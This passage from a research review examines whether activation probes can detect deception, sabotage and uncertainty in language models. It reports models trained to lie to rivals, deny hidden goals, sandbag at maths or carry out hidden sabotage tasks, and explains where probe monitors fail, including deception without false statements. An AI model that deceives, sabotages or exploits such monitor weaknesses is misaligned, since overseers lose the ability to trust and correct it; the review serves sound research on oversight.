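Subsets of 8 to 15 directions nearly matched probes trained on the new datasets. The role-play activations therefore contained a distinction that transfers, but an ordinary probe mixed it with cues specific to role-play. For the last column, a language model read examples from the two ends of each direction and rated how well the contrast should generalise, without using data from the new situation. Using these ratings closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

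But the best subsets had little in common. Those that Yoo and Skapars selected on the full datasets contained 13, 7 and 14 directions, and five directions appeared in more than one subset. Random subsets of these sizes would have three or four such directions. These results don't suggest that one small set of directions works for every kind of deception.

### Scores below chance

Some probes do worse than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues tested their probes on cases in which Mistral Small 24B denied having hazardous knowledge that it had shown elsewhere. Eleven of the twelve probe and layer combinations scored between 0.12 and 0.19. They conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

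Jayabahu uses a simple game to show how a score can reverse while the truth remains readable. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical in these conversations, so the training data can't determine which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. A probe that detects the prescribed answer scores cases high when the true bit is 0, so its AUROC for the truth is 0. On rival cases, any probe's AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1.

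One version of Gemma 2 9B learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. In that model, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, while a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. If the information about the bit had disappeared, the first probe should have scored about 0.5. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994, but anyone using the probe as a monitor would first need to know that the listener was a rival.

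Even perfect accuracy on honest cases doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu trained one probe on a reference prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and another on a variant of that prompt. Both probes correctly classified every held-out ally case in the variant, but on the variant's rival cases one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. A researcher who retrained the probe for each prompt could mistake this gap for a change in the model.

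The solution needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have. The successful probe also had about twice as much training data, so separating the labels may not account for all of its advantage. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with prompts from which the model had to work out the bit. A probe trained on both listeners was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't simply reading a copied token, though the model in that test lied to only some rivals. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Steering the fully deceptive Gemma model along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

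More answer options also help separate the labels. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that with two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting the lie and choosing the other option. One such probe scored 0.985 within a single condition but fell to chance when the researchers trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. With more than two options, detecting the lie no longer identifies the right answer, and a different readout continued to work.

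Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains failures in other studies. The probes that Moustafa and colleagues used were trained on data that included lies, so truth and the prescribed answer did not always coincide, but other labels may have coincided with truth. If honest training replies tended to sound cautious, for example, a probe that detected caution would rate a false denial of dangerous knowledge as honest and an admission as deceptive. A probe trained on half of the dataset of denials and admissions had an AUROC of about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations distinguished the two, although the wording of the replies probably would as well. The reversal also occurred with another model and probe. Moustafa and colleagues point out that Liars' Bench, the benchmark that supplied the denials, reports an AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The reversal was much weaker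 in Gemma 2 27B, where probes trained on a mixture of lies scored between 0.35 and 0.54.

### Sabotage and unspoken deception

The best positive results come from larger and more varied training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement the model should know to be false. They call a falsehood "contextual" if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool result, and "introspective" if labelling it requires further knowledge of the model. Nearly all the training examples are contextual. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

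One study tested probes on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sabotage benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models monitoring the agents' visible actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

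The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, while the agent's activations can carry information from it. A probe that detected only the hidden instruction would wrongly flag the steps before the sabotage began, but it could still score well if most of the harmless steps came from runs without that instruction. Testing the probes only on runs with the instruction would show how well they detect the sabotage itself.

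The introspective tests are more relevant to unspoken deception. In eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 in five models, 0.81 and 0.83 in the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 in one trained to underperform at maths. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had largely failed on them, so the richer data and new probe design seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only cases where a monitor of the written reasoning agreed with the label, which may have removed the hardest cases.

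However, reading the inner layers may not have been necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying that its answer was untruthful. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, slightly above the 0.908 of the most complex probe.

The eighth model serves as a control because it secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, only to users marked as enterprise customers. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same denials to free users, so the probe is responding to more than the topic or the altered weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which doesn't believe it has the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, where detection rose to 0.93 once the conversation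 included an example of the hidden behaviour. But if an unflagged denial can mean that the model wasn't lying, it can't be counted as a failure of the probe without an independent test of what the model believes.

### High AUROC, low detection

A monitor that runs all day has to keep false alarms rare, and AUROC is a poor measure of performance under that condition. Suppose a monitor scores 100 honest runs and 10 deceptive ones. Two honest runs get the highest scores, followed by all ten deceptive runs and then the other 98 honest ones. Each deceptive run outranks 98 of the 100 honest runs, so the AUROC is 0.98. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, only one honest run may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to be above the scores of all ten deceptive runs, and the monitor misses them. It would catch all ten if the allowed rate were 2%.

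Zhang and colleagues got similar results. Their benchmark puts agents under pressure during everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, then compares the agents' reports with what they did. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without.

| False-alarm rate | Runs with false claims caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
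| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

With only 37 deceptive runs, the share caught at a 2% false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 71%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a 2% rate per turn would trigger an alarm in about 28% of honest runs if the errors were independent. The errors were probably more clustered, which would lower that figure. If the AUROC of 0.979 is per run, at most about 5% of honest runs could have triggered an alarm, because each one that did would score higher than the 43% of deceptive runs that the probe missed.

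The usefulness of such a monitor would depend on how often agents deceive. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 25% of the runs the judge could decide, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. At the lower rate, about 17 of 1,000 runs would be deceptive. A monitor that caught 56.8% of these and flagged 2% of honest runs would raise about ten correct alarms and twenty false ones.

Zhang and colleagues also took the activations from a different model than the one that made the false claims. They replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained the probe on GLM's activations. The probe detects how a reader processes a report that contradicts the record, so its AUROC of 0.979 is not evidence of a deceptive state in Gemini. Probes trained on a reader's activations might do equally well on the sabotage transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. If they did, the success of Hollinsworth and colleagues'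 probes could also be explained without a signature of deception in the agent.

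## When does a signature show a cognitive state?

A probe can work well on new data and still be named after the wrong cognitive state. Brain scans raise the same problem. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, for example, but learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, uses the term reverse inference for inferring a mental process from brain activity. Inferring fear from amygdala activity would be logically valid only if nothing but fear activated the region.

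Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack measured how much for Broca's area, a region that neuroscientists associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely when language is involved. Someone who thought language processing was 50% likely should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity, which is a fairly small change.

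### Base rates

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change our estimate:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

Suppose a probe for uncertainty flags 90% of the answers a model is uncertain about and 5% of its other answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are uncertain | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged answer is uncertain |
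|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Half the examples in a set of contrast pairs are positive by design, so researchers usually test probes under conditions like those in the 50% row. A monitor for a rare state operates closer to the 1% row, where most of the same probe's flags are false.

The false-alarm rate can change as well, because it depends on what else the data contain. If the probe also responds to long questions, the problem won't appear in a test set of short ones. With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a base rate of 1%, only 4% of flagged answers would be uncertain.

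Poldrack suggests looking for more selective signals and combining them with other evidence, such as behaviour. If a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again, we might put the chance that it is uncertain at 50%, and a flag from the probe would then raise that to 95%. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence don't share a cause, such as an oddly worded question.

Bayes' rule can't correct a mistake in the labels. Neuroscientists know which task a person was doing in the scanner, but they have to assume which mental process the task involved. Similarly, researchers who study models know what the prompt said, but not what state it put the model in.

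### What is different about models

Some of the practical problems are the same for brains and models. In *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013) trained classifiers on brain scans from 19 studies. Two scans from the same study tended to be more alike than two scans of the same experimental condition, so a careless design would have produced "a study detector". Using one benchmark for each mode of reasoning creates the same problem in models. Schwartz et al. dealt with it by using only labels that appeared in at least two studies and testing the classifiers on unseen studies, where they still did better than chance.

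Researchers have much better access to a model than to a brain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can read every activation, make precise changes and restart the model with no memory of earlier trials. Researchers can also make a signal more selective, which Poldrack could not do with Broca's area. For example, if an uncertainty probe responds to long questions, they can add long, easy questions to its training data.

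Behavioural evidence is harder to get. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because the models only produced text and did not plan far ahead. The AI agents in recent deception benchmarks are less limited, and they leave long records of actions that researchers can compare with a probe's scores.

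### Information, use and misrepresentation

Suppose researchers train a probe to separate trivia questions that a model gets wrong from those it gets right, and they call the direction it finds "uncertainty". The probe's score at the end of a question is higher when the model goes on to answer wrongly. Whether "uncertainty" is the right name is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after.

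To answer it, the researchers first have to define uncertainty. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2026) observes that language-processing researchers often skip this step for terms such as "reasoning". The obvious definitions of uncertainty don't always give the same result. Asked for a prime number below 100, a model may spread its probabilities over the 25 correct answers without doubting any of them. Asked about a popular myth, it may give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the researchers define a model's uncertainty about a question as how much its answers contradict each other when it is asked many times.

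*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. Harding wrote them for properties of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, but they can be extended to properties of the model.

The first criterion is information, which a successful probe on held-out questions can establish. Information theory puts a lower limit on the amount:

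information ≥ entropy of the label − average loss of the probe

If half the questions are labelled uncertain, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about uncertainty. Carrying information is a weak requirement, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can carry a lot of information about something without representing it, if nothing in the system uses it as information about that thing.

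To test Harding's criterion of use, researchers remove information from a model's activations and check that the output gets worse "in an expected way". For example, if they remove the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switched to "was", the edit would have changed something other than number.

Suppose the model adds a warning to 60% of its uncertain answers and 10% of the others. After an edit that removes information about its uncertainty, it should warn about equally often in both cases, perhaps 35% of the time. If it stopped giving warnings, the edit would probably have pushed it towards certainty instead of removing the information. The edit should also leave other properties, such as topic and tone, unchanged, which researchers can check with further probes. If they can't change uncertainty without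 also changing tone, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

The remaining criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly. In Harding's example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations to represent the word as a noun should make the model accept the sentence. To test for misrepresentation of uncertainty, researchers could look for questions on which the model contradicts itself but the score is low and there is no warning. Raising the score should make the warning appear. This test would be impossible if they had defined uncertainty as a high score, because the score could then never be wrong.

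In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) similarly edited activations to correct models' wrong inferences about what other people believe. However, the representations were sensitive to changes in the prompt, so a correction that works for one wording may not work for another.

Philosophers disagree about how closely representation is tied to success. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires a representation to carry information that the system can exploit to behave robustly, though not necessarily successfully. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. By this standard, a model that used its uncertainty signature backwards, warning people about the answers it was sure of, could still represent uncertainty. But it would fail Harding's test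 of use, because removing the information would improve its answers.

### Why accuracy and coherence are not enough

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) shows how an accurate probe can measure something other than truth. The researchers trained probes on LLaMA 30B to recognise true statements. The probes were 81–83% accurate on science, a subject not in their training data, but only 37–41% accurate on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements only to 53–60%.

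The probes had probably learned something that accompanies truth only in sentences without negation. Probes could also learn many other properties instead of truth, such as being both true and widely believed, or both true and easy to check online. Better datasets can rule out some of these, but researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

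Coherence avoids the need for labels. Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a probe should give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where the second term stops the probe from always choosing 0.5. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it has a loss of only 0.0009, although it ignores truth. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly this result in LLaMA's last layer. The probe's average outputs were 0.968 and 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%. More logic wouldn't solve the problem, because the probability that a claim is true and widely believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

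Even a probe that is accurate on every dataset might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices correctly by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, and the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions.

An uncertainty probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to predict errors without detecting uncertainty. Suppose the model is often wrong about dates but gives the same wrong date each time it is asked a given question. The probe may learn to flag questions about dates, which would predict errors well.

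### Four standards for belief

Since neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself, Herrmann and Levinstein later combined them with two other standards. A representation can meet each of the four to a different degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The last column of the table adapts the standards to the uncertainty signature.

| Standard | Requirement for a belief | Test for the uncertainty signature |
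|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the truth | When the score implies a 30% chance of a contradictory answer, contradictions occur about 30% of the time |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | If the model is 90% sure of one claim and 80% sure of another, the score puts it between 70% and 80% sure of both |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for every subject | A probe trained on history also works on arithmetic and programming |
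| Use | It guides what the model does | Without the information, warnings no longer depend on whether the model is uncertain |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we have to assume the speaker is usually right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

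The uniformity requirement is easier to dispute, since it is there partly to make representations useful to people interpreting the model. A model might have one mechanism for doubting facts and another for doubting sums. Neither would meet the standard, but each could be a good signature of a narrower state.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these standards to language models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. This is encouraging, although varied data could also teach a probe to combine several cues that each work for one subject. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some philosophical accounts. Their evidence for use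 comes from steering, so its strength depends on how much steering can prove.

### What steering and ablation can prove

Steering tests whether a pattern can produce an effect. If adding the uncertainty direction produces more warnings, something later in the model responds to that direction, but the warnings the model normally gives might have a different cause. Ablation, which removes the direction, tests whether those warnings depend on it.

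Ablation comes closer to explaining normal behaviour, because it removes something from an ordinary run. To remove a direction v̂ of length 1 from an activation h, researchers compute

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

With v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 5), the score is 6.4 before the edit. The edit changes the activation to (0.16, −0.12), which has a score of 0. If scores on ordinary text range from 4 to 8, a score of 0 is far outside the normal range, and any strange behaviour might be caused by the unusual activation instead of the loss of information. Setting every score to the average, say 6, also removes the differences between questions but keeps the score within the normal range. The activation would then become (3.76, 4.68).

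Another option is to swap the scores of two real questions, one that the model is sure about and one that it isn't. The warning should then move to the other question. Each score is normal on its own, though a high uncertainty score on a familiar question may not be. Harding recommends keeping edits as small as possible.

A negative result from ablation is hard to interpret because models often store the same information in several places, so removing one direction may have no effect if the model can use another. The dozens of directions that separate deceptive from honest arguments suggest this kind of redundancy. A positive result can also mislead, because any edit that damages the model's writing might reduce the number of warnings.

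Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, calculate the effect of tiny edits instead of making large ones. They use the gradient of the model's prediction error, which shows how sensitive the error is to a small change in any direction. They measure how much of the squared gradient lies within the directions that a probe uses for a concept. If those directions make up 10 of 1,000 dimensions, the expected share for random directions is 1%. An actual share of 4% is double that twice over, so it scores 2. They then subtract the score for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

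One study tracked twelve linguistic concepts through the training of two small models. In one layer of the larger model, the measured sensitivity of predictions to parts of speech peaked early and then fell, while probe accuracy usually kept improving during training. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the model's predictions are to a concept. The fall doesn't show that the model stopped using parts of speech, because the model may have had few errors left that depended on them.

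Researchers who find a component that affects behaviour still have to explain how it does so. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that located factual information in a model's middle layers but found that this location poorly predicted where edits would change the facts. The paper compares this with research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which circuits were involved but understood them better only after proposing the steps of the computation. For uncertainty, an account of these steps would explain how conflicting answers raise the score and how later layers turn a high score into a warning. Researchers could then test each step separately.

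Even a complete account might describe the wrong kind of state. The direction could represent anyone's uncertainty, not only the model's, much as Claude's emotion vectors respond to the emotions of characters in a story. Steering would then produce hesitant writing whether or not the model could answer correctly. One test would be to give the model a story in which a nervous student struggles to add two and two. A signature of the model's own uncertainty should stay low, because the model can do the sum.

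If the signature also passed this test, a functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, would have good reason to call it uncertainty. Someone who thinks uncertainty also requires a feeling of doubt would not be convinced, and neither steering nor ablation could settle that disagreement.

### Whose categories?

"Uncertainty" is a category from human psychology, and it may not match how a model works. Such categories have caused problems even in brain research. Early studies found that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict in a task, and many papers then treated its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, later research showed that mental or physical effort activates the same region even without conflict. Poldrack thought the categories in existing databases were too coarse to match the organisation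 of the mind, and hoped scientists would develop a detailed, shared list of mental processes.

Schwartz and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by labelling scans with what people saw and did, using terms such as "words", "read" and "button press". Researchers could likewise call a probe on a language model a detector of prompts that mention an evaluator, instead of a detector of evaluation awareness. Such labels are less interesting, but researchers can be sure they are correct.

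The main argument for borrowing psychological terms is that they help us predict what a model will do. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder considers it productive to attribute beliefs to a system whose behaviour is coherent enough for us to infer what it will try to do. For example, if a model is uncertain in something like the human sense, we can expect it to look up the answer when it has a search tool, even if no one has tested this. Human terms may also suit models better than they suit most machines, because models learn from human writing.

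Some critics reject terms like "belief" on principle. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models only stitch together sequences of words, and Shanahan argued in 2022 that a system that just predicts words can't have beliefs in the full sense. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but tracking the truth helped them reproduce, and tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. This argument shows that models could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

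Using a weaker term than "belief" doesn't necessarily end the argument. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an imagined dialogue, the speaker switches from "belief" to "belief-like representation" and then to "pseudo-probability representations", and the audience objects every time. The speaker fairly points out that the probabilities people give often break the rules of probability too.

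Other researchers would prefer to find the categories in the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim titled a 2025 paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, and Harding expects some of the properties researchers need to control for to be "alien" to human concepts. For example, a model might process rare names and spelling mistakes the same way because both make the next word hard to predict. People have no everyday word for that state, and a probe for uncertainty might detect it only by accident.

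But starting from the model doesn't remove human assumptions. Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers still choose which components and behaviours to study, and still interpret the results. Neuroscientists had hoped detailed maps of the brain's connections would show how its abilities work, but the results were disappointing, partly because circuits and functions rarely match one to one.

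Researchers can sometimes use experiments to choose between two sets of categories. Henson (2006) recommends forward inference, which uses different patterns of brain activity to choose between theories. Suppose that a model has a single state of uncertainty according to one theory, and separate states for missing facts and ambiguous questions according to another. If removing one direction reduces warnings only about missing facts, and removing another reduces them only about ambiguous questions, the results favor the theory with two states. Researchers can reach this conclusion without knowing what else the two directions respond to.

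In other cases, the evidence may not favour any label. *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector* discusses models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically, or it might have only a conditioned reflex. Telling these apart requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. There may be no fact that settles those claims, in which case a deception probe would have no correct label to learn.

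A clear label can still be too narrow for its purpose. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Even a valid detector of falsehoods could therefore miss their deception.

On a deflationary view, a useful predictor doesn't need a mental label. A company that sends flagged answers to a human reviewer only needs to know that those answers are wrong more often than others. It could call the measure an error score and avoid the philosophical dispute. This would work well for trivia, because reviewers can check the answers and adjust the threshold if the score becomes less reliable.

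It would work less well for deception, because developers may never find out which of an agent's reports were lies. They need a reason to expect a probe to work in cases they can't check, and an accurate theory of the state would provide one. For instance, a signature of uncertainty should fall when the model receives the missing fact and rise when two trusted sources disagree, whatever the subject. Neither prediction follows from the name "error score", so a developer who uses that name has to test the score again in each new setting.
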